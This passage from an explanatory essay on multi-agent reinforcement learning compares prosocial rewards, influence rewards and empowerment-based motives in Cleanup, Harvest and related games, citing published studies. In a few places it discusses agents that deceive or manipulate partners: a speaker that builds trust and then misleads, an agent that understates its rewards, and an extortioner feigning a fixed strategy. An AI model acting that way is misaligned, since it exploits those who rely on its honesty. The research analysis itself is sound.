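A partner that can model the agent in return can also refuse the extortioner's terms. Defecting until the terms improve lowers the partner's payoff by about 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by about 2.73. If the extortioner is still learning, its larger loss gives it a good reason to back down. If its strategy is fixed, holding out achieves nothing and the partner would do better to accept the 1.91. The partner therefore needs to know whether the extortioner's strategy can change, and the extortioner does better if it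 can convince the partner that its strategy is fixed.

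## Prosocial rewards without a model of other minds

A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with others until it can predict how they will respond. If a designer adds the other agents' rewards to its objective, the agent has a reason to cooperate from the start. It also receives those rewards directly, so it doesn't have to infer how well the others are doing. In the four-way comparison, these agents are the prosocial ones without a model of others.

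### Penalties for being ahead and behind

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues built the best-known agents of this kind from a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. Inequity aversion is a penalty on earning more than others, less than others, or both. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from this reward instead of its ordinary one:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

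Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward at that step, and the sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt, though neither depends on anyone's expectations, whereas guilt aversion does.

The penalties can't compare raw rewards, because apples arrive at different times. An agent that ate one would be ahead of everybody for a single step and level again on the next. So e is a running total that fades:

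eⱼ now = γλ × eⱼ one step ago + rⱼ

The discount factor γ and a second setting λ, both between 0 and 1, control how fast each agent's running total fades. Every agent can see all the totals.

Suppose γλ is 0.9, α is 5 and β is 0.05. (Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these values of α and β.) An agent in a group of five has a running total of 5 and eats an apple, which brings its total to 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The other agents' totals are now 7.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The agent is 2 behind the leader, which reduces its reward by 5/4 × 2 = 2.5. It is ahead of the rest by 2, 2 and 4, which takes off another 0.05/4 × 8 = 0.1. Although it ate an apple, its reward for the step is 1 − 2.5 − 0.1 = −1.6.

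If only the penalty for being behind applied, the agent's reward for eating an apple would be −1.5. If it fined the leader instead, it would lose 1 point, lowering its total to 3.5, and the leader's total would drop to −42.5. Nobody would then be ahead of the agent, so its reward would be −1, which is higher than the reward for eating even when only that step is counted.

The penalty for being ahead is small by comparison, but it applies at every step until the gap fades. Eating one extra apple while ahead of everybody reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 at first and by 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 in total. The fading rate matters as much as β, since raising γλ from 0.9 to 0.96 would increase the total penalty to 1.25, which is more than the reward for the apple.

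The two penalties have opposite effects on how an agent values its partner's payoff. In a one-shot two-player game, an agent that is ahead maximizes (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times its partner's, so its social weight w is β/(1 − β), which is positive for any β between 0 and 1. An agent that is behind has a w of −α/(1 + α), or about −0.83 when α is 5, so it is hostile to anyone richer. This hostility can help a group only indirectly.

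Hughes and colleagues saw both attitudes in small games where two players were in separate rooms. Agents averse to having less than the other player pressed a button that removed the apples from a richer player's room, although they gained nothing by it. Agents averse to having more gave away apples they could have eaten themselves.

### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues then tested the penalties separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to being ahead, they found solutions in which two of them regularly cleaned the river. Aversion to being behind didn't help there. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead produced only a small improvement, while a single agent averse to being behind was enough to keep the apples growing. That agent fined others that ate too fast, and the fines took away many points.

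Jaques and colleagues list collective scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse groups, compared with 89 and 485 for selfish learners. The inequity-averse scores come from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues and the selfish ones from a new baseline, so the comparison is approximate.

An agent that is ahead can quickly lose its lead by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for others to eat. Fines don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents must instead leave some apples uneaten, and the penalty for being ahead varies with the exact arrangement of apples, so it is a noisy signal of which ones to leave. A fine, by contrast, is imposed when and where an agent overeats.

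Hughes and colleagues also give a simplified argument for why Cleanup needs so many agents averse to being ahead. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, and that a fraction x of a large group cooperates. A defector is then x(d − c) ahead of the group average. With a penalty weight of β on that lead, it gets

d − βx(d − c),

which is less than c when x is greater than 1/β. If β is 2, defecting stops paying once more than half the group cooperates. Below that point, a defector isn't far enough ahead of the average for the penalty to matter, and it keeps defecting. (This β applies to the whole short-term gain, so it isn't comparable to the 0.05 charged at every step.) The penalty therefore turns the dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt.

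In a further test, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties and changed nothing else. The benefit disappeared, both for aversion to being ahead in Cleanup and for aversion to being behind in Harvest, so including fairness in the agents' objective was not enough to make them cooperate. A dirty river or an empty patch hurts a selfish agent too, but only long after the act that caused it, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. A prompt penalty gives the agent earlier feedback. Part of the gain credited to a prosocial motive therefore comes from easier learning, and a selfish agent with better foresight might get that part some other way.

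### Later tests of inequity aversion

Newer results have been less favorable. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in four-player Cleanup. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), inequity-averse groups in Harvest improved quickly, peaked, and then got worse with more training. A method that combines altruism with fairness learned more slowly but kept improving, and finished at about the level of the inequity-averse groups' peak.

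Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retuned inequity aversion with a different learning algorithm. In Cleanup, agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the running total, which counts only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

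In a seven-player version of Harvest, inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935 points per episode. The agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit lowered the group's score by 51 points, so a group that ate nothing would reach that average after about 38 hits. Inequity aversion also did worse as groups grew, since each agent had more others to fall behind.

These experiments all treat a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody behaved selfishly. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested a case where that assumption fails, a ten-player Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest. The low earners fell behind no matter how well everybody behaved. Under inequity aversion, the low earners learned to stop moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

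The remedy was to rescale each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest value it has reached and 1 is the highest. A low earner doing as well as it ever has then counts as level with a high earner doing the same. With this and two other changes, both kinds of agent harvested actively and attacked each other less. But the rescaled penalty no longer pushes agents toward equal outcomes, because an agent that earns a third as much per apple can count as level with one that earns three times as much.

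### Rewarding the group's total

A simpler prosocial reward adds other agents' rewards to an agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that in a two-player Stag Hunt, increasing the weight either player gives the other's reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting stag. Above some weight, one prosocial player is enough for the pair to end up hunting stag.

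In the Stag Hunt described earlier, an agent with w = 2 hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner learns from experience that the agent will hunt stag, and joins it. Both then get 4, whereas the prosocial agent would have got 2 in a selfish pair that settled on hare. So a designer who cared only about their own agent's payoff could have a reason to make it prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer avoided weights as high as 2 in their experiments because an agent whose weight w is above 1 will sometimes give up more than its partner gains. At w = 1, a single prosocial agent in a simple Stag Hunt worked almost as well as two. A single prosocial agent helped less in a grid game where the stag chases the nearest player. While both players are still exploring at random, the chased player usually meets the stag alone and gets hurt, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away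 from the stag.

Larger groups were harder to shift toward cooperation. When five players formed a star, with one in the center connected to the other four, making the central player prosocial greatly improved the whole group's chances of cooperating. When all five were connected to each other, making one player prosocial had little effect.

In another five-player game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Even groups of five prosocial agents coordinated badly. Suppose everyone chooses 2. An agent that moves to 3 loses 1 point and raises nobody's payoff, because the lowest effort is still 2. No positive social weight makes that worthwhile. The agent would need to expect the others to move too, and a prosocial reward doesn't create that expectation.

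Rewarding agents for others' success can be enough to produce cooperation when greed is the obstacle. Mohamed and colleagues used a game called Escape Room, in which at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point, and each agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door (2 × 10 − 3). Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. Agents rewarded for others' success reached 17, but the same individuals pulled the lever and lost points in every episode.

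Cleanup produces the same kind of inequality. Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five in which each agent's reward was its own plus a weight times the sum of the other four agents' rewards. They tried weights from 0 to 2. A weight of 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest, and it raised collective return in each. But returns within these groups were extremely unequal. In every Cleanup group that scored more than 20 points in total, at least one agent scored zero or less.

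Two later papers confirm this. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, one of four agents under a collective reward monopolized the apples while another mainly cleaned. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents for the average success of the others, groups of five collected 1,530 apples in Cleanup, the most of any method they tried, but the poorest agent got none. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

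The division of labor suits a reward for the group's total. That reward doesn't depend on who eats, and permanent cleaners save the group a lot of walking because the river is some distance from the apples. A cleaner that values others' apples nearly as much as its own has little reason to leave the river. But an agent that gets no apples has gained nothing from its group's prosocial motives, as measured by its original reward.

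In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues found that a group could also earn a very high total reward when one agent never learned to collect apples, because fewer agents were then collecting them. They excluded those runs from their main results.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use "social value orientation" for a person's preferred division of rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by expressing the division as an angle:

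actual angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

reward = own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|

The constant k sets how much the preference matters. A target of 0° means everything for oneself, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means everything for others. If an agent has 3 points and the others average 1, its angle is about 18°. The angle is 45° whenever the agent's points equal the others' average, whether both are 1 or 100, so an agent with a 45° target prefers an even split but gets no extra reward for making everybody richer. With a positive w, by contrast, more for others is always better.

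McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Targets in the population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
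| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Complete altruists all want someone else to have the apples. In the 90° populations, most agents worked for others and a few specialized in eating, which explains the high returns and low equality. The mixed populations, which averaged 75°, avoided this, and in Cleanup they also collected more than three times as much.

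McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the higher rewards in mixed populations, but the evidence that diversity itself helps is weak. Across all their runs, the median agent in a mixed population earned 27.8 in Harvest and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 in uniform populations. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, and the targets in the mixed populations had a standard deviation of only about 6° to 11°, so the improvement could come from agents being less than completely altruistic rather than from variety. Among the mixed populations, greater spread helped slightly in Harvest when the average target was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

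This reward also causes problems when agents are unequal. In the Harvest game where apples were worth less to some agents, Demir and colleagues found that low earners aimed their beams at high earners because temporarily removing them from the game brought the division closer to 45°.

### Getting access to others' rewards

All of these agents learn from other agents' true rewards, which are available in simulation but usually not in the real world. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. However, agents may need others' rewards only during training. Those of Mohamed and colleagues afterward acted on what they could observe in the game, whereas those of Hughes and colleagues could see everyone's running reward total while they played.

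Demir and colleagues relaxed the requirement further. Their agents learned the running reward totals only of agents they could see, and passed on what they knew about the rest. This worked about as well as giving every agent all the totals. It still depends on nearby agents revealing their rewards honestly, and a selfish agent might prefer to understate its own so that partners averse to being ahead would do more of the work.

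An agent can also estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues did better with such estimates, combined with a forecast of future rewards, than with the true rewards. But estimating another agent's rewards is a form of other-modeling, so agents that do this have the model of others they were supposed to lack.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

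A fixed concern for others also lets selfish partners exploit an agent. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with w above 2/3 always cooperates, so a selfish partner gets 5 points and the agent gets none. Cooperating is still the right choice by the agent's own objective, since defecting too would have left the pair with 2 points in total instead of 5. But mutual cooperation would have produced 6, and an agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to do the same.

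Repetition doesn't help if the agent keeps cooperating with a defector. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded a language-model shaper for both players' payoffs, it kept cooperating with a defector.

Hughes and colleagues concede that their agents averse to earning more than others are "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that Cleanup requires a whole group of them. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that prosocial agents can be exploited in social dilemmas. They add that even in a Stag Hunt, an agent does better by being selfish if its partner won't adapt.

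Aversion to being ahead offers some protection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that cooperates with a defector isn't ahead. With only that penalty, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p should cooperate when p(5β − 1) is greater than 1. At β = 0.6, it cooperates if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do so. How well it avoids being exploited then depends on how well it can estimate p.

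Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional cooperation, in which the agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. The agent must therefore be able to tell whether its partner is cooperating, which can be difficult in a game like Cleanup, where most of the map is out of view. In later work, which Jaques and colleagues describe, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents to decide when to cooperate using only their own past rewards. These agents don't need to see anyone else's rewards. They also don't need a theory of mind, since they can treat an unexpectedly low reward as a sign of defection without considering what their partner wants or believes. But bad luck can also lower an agent's reward, so the agent may punish a partner who did nothing wrong.

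## Rewarding agents for influencing others

An agent can usually see what others do more easily than how well they are doing. Jaques and colleagues used this fact to design an influence reward, which an agent earns by changing other agents' actions, whether or not the change benefits those agents. The agent doesn't need to know anyone else's rewards, but it must be able to predict how others would have behaved if it had acted differently.

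### How the reward works

Each agent learns from a weighted sum of two quantities:

reward = α × environmental reward + β × influence

The environmental reward is the agent's ordinary score from apples and fines. To calculate its influence on a partner, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It predicts how likely the partner is to choose each possible response to what the agent actually did.
2. It imagines other actions it could have taken in the same situation, and predicts the partner's response to each.
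3. It averages these predictions, giving more weight to the actions it was more likely to take. The average describes how the partner would behave if it took no account of the agent.
4. It measures how far the response to its actual action is from that average.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

influence = Σ p(b | a) × ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

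p(b) = Σ p(b | a′) × p(a′)

Here a is the agent's actual action, a′ runs over all the actions it could have taken, and b runs over the partner's possible responses. All the probabilities are for one particular situation. With several partners, the agent adds up its influence on each.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup can walk toward the apple field or stand still. Its partner is at the river and can't see the apples. The partner leaves the river with probability 0.9 if the agent walks and 0.1 if it stands still. If the agent is equally likely to do either, the partner leaves half the time. When the agent walks, its influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Standing still earns the same. If the partner ignored the agent, both actions would earn zero.

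If the agent instead stands still 80% of the time, the partner leaves with an average probability of 0.26, so standing still earns only 0.08 while walking earns 0.92. The agent's average influence, weighted by how often it takes each action, falls to 0.25.

Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals, in expectation, the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. Mutual information is zero if either agent's action never varies, so an agent that always stands still gets no influence reward. Neither does an agent that always cleans the river, even if its partner depends heavily on it.

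LOLA agents also act to change their partners, but they value each change by how much it benefits the agents themselves. The influence reward gives equal credit for changes of the same size. Suppose a partner in Harvest backs away from an apple with probability 0.9 if the agent turns to aim its fining beam, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If the agent aims half the time, its influence is again 0.37, and it may get the apple as well. The partner's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, so the social weight w is still zero and the influence reward is not prosocial. It could still lead to cooperation if helping others or coordinating with them is a good way to influence them.

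### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in groups of five agents playing Cleanup and Harvest, with five training runs for each setting.

In the first experiment, agents calculated their influence during training using direct access to their partners' policies. Some agents, the influencers, acted first and were rewarded for influencing others. The rest could respond to the influencers' actions but earned no influence reward. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Agents that could see others' actions but had no influence reward did better than ordinary selfish learners, and groups with influencers eventually did better still.

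One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple, while the other agents wandered around as they waited for apples to grow. A partner that couldn't see the apple field could therefore tell from the influencer's movements whether there were apples to collect. Another partner, cleaning the river, could tell when no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance that honeybees use to tell each other where food is.

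However, in the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received a reward for being influenced. This gave them a reason to respond to the influencer even when doing so didn't help them find apples, so the result isn't due only to rewarding the influencer.

The second experiment gave agents a separate message channel. At every step, each agent sent one symbol to all the others. The best settings used nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The influence reward applied only to the choice of symbol, and agents learned to move, eat and clean from their environmental reward alone. Without the influence reward, speakers used symbols less consistently and listeners showed almost no sign of responding to them.

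In the third experiment, each agent learned its own model of the others. Part of its neural network predicted every other agent's next action from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the game. The agent used these predictions to calculate its influence, so it no longer needed access to the others' policies. Every agent could influence every other, but an agent was rewarded only for influencing those it could see, because its predictions about the rest were less reliable.

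These are the final collective rewards that Jaques and colleagues list:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, direct access to policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat the selfish learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model had the highest score in Cleanup but scored only about 100 points more than the selfish learners in Harvest. These results give little basis for choosing a version for an unfamiliar game.

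### The model without the reward

The most informative comparison comes from the third experiment. Jaques and colleagues trained a control group with the same model of other agents but no reward for influence. These agents collected more than the selfish learners without a model and less than the influence agents. Learning to model others therefore helped selfish agents somewhat, and rewarding them for influence helped more. (The comparison appears only as learning curves, so it is hard to put an exact size on either gain.)

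The selfish agents in the control group had a model of other agents but did not use its predictions to choose actions. Only the influence reward used those predictions. The model and the policy shared the network layers that process the image of the game, so training the model could teach those layers to pick out useful features, such as where other agents are heading. The selfish agents may have gained simply because their policy could use these features.

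The comparison also lacks prosocial agents with the learned model, one of the four kinds of agent needed to separate the effect of modeling from the effect of motive. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on the group's total reward, but didn't give those agents the model. Their results therefore can't show whether the model would have helped prosocial agents more than it helped selfish ones.

The control agents and the influence agents also trained their models differently. Jaques and colleagues tuned each version separately. In Cleanup, the weight on predicting others' actions was 1.3 for the control agents and 15.0 for the influence agents. In Harvest, the weights were 1.7 and 10.9. The influence agents also trained their models only on partners they could see, while the control agents trained on everyone. Some of the influence agents' advantage could therefore come from better predictions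 or better-trained image layers.

I think the comparison still has some value. If a weight of 15.0 had also been best for the control agents, a thorough search should have found it. Tuning each version separately is a fair way to test how well each can do, but it makes it hard to tell why one does better. Running the control agents again with the influence agents' settings would be a simple check.

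Jaques and colleagues reported results from the best setting for each version. The influence versions had extra settings to tune, such as the weight β and how gradually to introduce the reward, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. To address this, they also plotted the average of the five best settings for each version, and the influence agents still scored higher.

They also left out the Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Dropping runs because of their results can bias a comparison if one version fails more often than another. As a second check, they multiplied the total reward by the equality score, and the influence agents also scored higher on this measure.

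Even a high and fairly equal score in Harvest doesn't prove that agents restrained themselves. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents learned to use a beam to remove one another from the game temporarily. The apples lasted because fewer agents were there to eat them. In Jaques and colleagues' version, the beam fines its target instead of removing it, but a fine can also keep others away.

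### Later tests

Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues released public versions of Cleanup and Harvest in *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (2019). Later tests in the two games have been less encouraging for the influence reward.

In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents, each with a learned model of the others and a reward for influencing them. In Cleanup, these groups did only marginally better than selfish learners. Groups with varied social value orientations, most of them highly altruistic, did much better. In Harvest, most methods produced similar results.

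Xiang and colleagues trained for at most 1 million steps, and they used a different learning algorithm, PPO. In the first experiment of the original study, Jaques and colleagues planned to spend at least 20 million steps just phasing in the influence reward. Xiang and colleagues' result shows that the influence reward doesn't produce cooperation quickly, but it may still do so with enough training.

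The most interesting comparison was with curious agents, which earned a bonus for reaching situations that their model of the game predicted badly. They got no special reward for affecting anyone, yet did about as well in Cleanup as the influence agents. An influence reward also encourages agents to vary what they do, because an action that never varies has no measurable influence. So at least part of its benefit may come from better exploration, which makes agents more likely to discover that cleaning the river eventually produces apples.

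To encourage exploration, *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for influencing one another in ways that make unfamiliar situations more likely. This reward favors influence that leads to novelty, whether or not it improves anyone's welfare.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity and influence bonuses and found no conclusive evidence that either changed the results in Cleanup or Harvest. This is weak evidence against the influence reward, because the thesis used PPO without tuning the settings, and PPO failed in Harvest regardless of the bonuses. It does suggest that designers can't expect the influence reward to work with every learning algorithm.

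*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better scores in both games than either the influence reward or inequity aversion. Its method adds an estimate of each agent's impact to the inequity-aversion reward, so it still relies on a prosocial reward. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of social dilemmas that includes several versions of Harvest, agents needed to share some of their rewards to get good results in every game. That analysis varied only the amount of sharing, so it doesn't rule out that an influence reward could have worked instead.

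### Whether influence is a prosocial motive

Jaques and colleagues built a small game to check that the reward worked as intended. One agent is trapped in a box. A second agent can open the box or ignore it and eat from an unlimited supply of apples. After training, an ordinary selfish agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward jumped when it did.

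The freed agent benefited, since it could now eat apples too. But the two agents had no conflict of interest, because the apples were unlimited and the second agent gave up almost nothing by opening the box. A harder test would make the apples scarce, so that freeing the other agent meant competing with it.

Another useful test would do the reverse and give the agent a way to lock up a partner that starts out free. Locking the box could change the partner's behavior as sharply as opening it does, and the agent would earn influence reward for the change. But a trapped partner may have few useful ways to respond afterward, so an agent that looks far enough ahead might keep its partner free. The agent would then have a reason to treat its partner well, but only as long as a free partner was easier to influence.

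Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be non-cooperative, but they argue that messages avoid this problem. A listener chooses its actions to maximize its own environmental reward and can ignore any message, so it will respond only if the message helps it. A speaker can therefore influence the listener only by sending useful information.

Their evidence fits this argument. Across 100 combinations of settings and training runs, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Listeners were also selective, since a speaker's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. But the correlation could partly reflect how well agents had learned, because a capable agent may be better at both using messages and collecting apples.

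The argument also assumes that a listener can quickly learn which messages to ignore. A listener that seeks only its own reward may adjust too slowly to protect itself, like the naive learner that M-FOS exploited. A speaker could send honest messages until the listener relied on them, then mislead it until it noticed. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker that lies loses influence when agents meet repeatedly, but that this may not protect the listener in a single encounter.

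A speaker also needs a reason to lie. In the best Cleanup setting, agents learned what to say from the influence reward alone, with no weight on the apples they collected. Such a speaker is rewarded for getting a response, so it gains nothing extra by sending the listener to the wrong place. The incentive to deceive comes from also rewarding the speaker for its own apples, as the best Harvest setting did. A speaker rewarded only for influence may therefore be safer to listen to, even though neither kind is rewarded for helping the listener.

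A message that helps the listener can still hurt everybody else. In Harvest, a speaker could gain influence by telling a listener where to find the last apple in a patch. The listener would get 1 point, but the patch would never grow back.

Influence can also help a group at the expense of the agent being influenced. If an agent gets its partner to spend more time cleaning the river, the group may collect more apples in total while the partner collects fewer. Human players of Cleanup faced the same trade-off in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), where those who contributed more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples. We therefore can't tell from the collective scores in Jaques and colleagues' work whether influence benefited the agents being influenced.

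### Using empowerment to hinder or help

Researchers have used a closely related quantity, empowerment, for openly hostile agents. Empowerment measures how much control an agent could have over what it later perceives. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations, taken over all possible action probabilities. In the earlier example of the agent and its partner at the river, this maximum is 0.37, even if the agent's actual action probabilities produce only 0.25.

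When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results an agent can bring about. A character that can stand still or step in four directions has an empowerment of ln 5, or about 1.61. In a corner, it can only stand still or step in two directions, so its empowerment is ln 3, or about 1.10. If another character blocks one of those two directions, its empowerment drops to ln 2, or about 0.69.

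Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used empowerment to create an adversary for a dungeon game. In its default form, the adversary chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment measures how much the adversary's actions could affect what the player perceives. It is the part of the formula most similar to the influence reward. Its weight is positive even though the adversary is hostile, which encourages the adversary to stay where it can interfere with the player.

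The adversary is hostile because it puts a negative weight on the player's empowerment. Blocking the cornered player's way out would reduce their empowerment by about 0.41, which is worth 0.20 to the adversary. If the weight were positive, the same calculation would give the character a reason to step aside.

When Guckelsberger and colleagues placed the two characters on a platform surrounded by lava, the adversary pushed the player in and blocked every way back. The researchers then gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but once the player was too weak to get back to the platform, it healed the player just enough to prevent death. A living player gave the adversary something to control, and when the researchers put less weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

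Someone who saw only the healing might take it for kindness. Similarly, someone who saw the box open in the trapped-agent game could not tell whether the agent cared about its partner or wanted more influence over it.

The adversary did all this with very little understanding of the player. It treated every action available to the player as equally likely and did not represent the player's goals. It relied on an accurate model of the game, including what lava does and where each character could move. The study was small, and the researchers controlled the player themselves and described what they saw, so it shows that such behavior is possible but not how often it would occur.

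Two years earlier, *Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton) had used the same approach to build a character that supports the player. According to CORDIS's *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, a report on the research, the companion tries to stay alive, help the player and sustain the player's empowerment. Changing the sign of one weight turns the motive from supporting the player's control to reducing it, while the method for predicting what each character can do stays the same.

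In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) made a similar change with agents whose strength they could vary. Two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon connected the pendulums' tips. An "egoistic" agent chose actions to increase its own empowerment, measured as its control over the angle of its own pendulum. An "altruistic" agent chose actions to increase the other agent's empowerment.

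The same selfish objective led two egoistic agents to dominance or cooperation, depending on their relative strength. When one was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, although each then had less empowerment than a dominant agent usually had.

Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic. The left-hand agent could now get upright in many cases where it had previously been too weak, and it needed less strength as its helper became stronger. In this system, whether a powerful partner helped or hindered the left-hand agent depended on whose empowerment the partner was trying to increase.

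They saw a comparable difference in simulated flocks, where each agent normally turns to match its neighbors. A flock of 125 egoistic agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions, which preserved more of each agent's control over its own heading. In a flock of 100, every agent except a chosen leader tried to increase the leader's empowerment. The followers lined up with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction. The followers gave up much of their own freedom to turn, while the leader gained more control over its heading.

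These results support the claim that whether a predictive skill helps or harms others depends on the agent's objective, though relative strength also matters. However, these agents mostly predict physical movement, and none represents another's beliefs or desires. Greater empowerment also does not guarantee greater welfare, since the followers in the flock would give their leader the same freedom to fly away from them even if it wanted company.

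## Rewards based on another agent's inferred welfare

Most of the prosocial agents described so far learned from other agents' true rewards. If an agent has to estimate how well others are doing, its objective becomes

objective = own payoff + w × estimated payoff of the partner

The agent's estimate of its partner's payoff affects its behavior as much as its social weight w does. If the estimate is always k times the true payoff, the agent behaves as though its weight were wk. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with w = 1 cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. If k = 0.3, the same agent acts as though w were 0.3, and defects on any partner it thinks is more than about 15% likely to cooperate. If k is negative, the agent confuses what its partner wants with what its partner wants to avoid, so it behaves like a hostile agent even though its objective is prosocial.

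### Trading places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that estimates how another agent is doing by imagining that the two have swapped places. In ordinary deep Q-learning, a neural network learns Q(s, a), the future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The empathic agent learns this function from its own rewards, and also learns a second function, Q_emp, which it uses to choose what to do. After each action:

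1. The agent observes its reward r and the new situation s′.
2. It constructs an imagined situation s″, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands where it is.
3. It scores both situations with its ordinary value function.
4. It adjusts Q_emp toward a weighted average of the two scores:

target = β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s″, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and each maximum is over the next action a′. The selfishness parameter β runs from 0 to 1, and the social weight w equals (1 − β)/β. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary selfish learner, and at β = 0 it considers only the other agent.

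In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, but continued without the cat if the cat was. Because the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot had a reason to get rid of it. Selfish robots harmed the cat most often. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived for less time at first, but eventually found ways to keep working without hurting the cat.

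The robot learned from its own accidents that collisions are bad, and it applied this to the cat. But it scored the cat's position by how well a robot could do there. Because a robot could step out of the way while the cat wandered at random, the method probably overestimated the cat's safety.

In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points. If it took five and the human took four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. The results were most equal at β = 0.5, or w = 1. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

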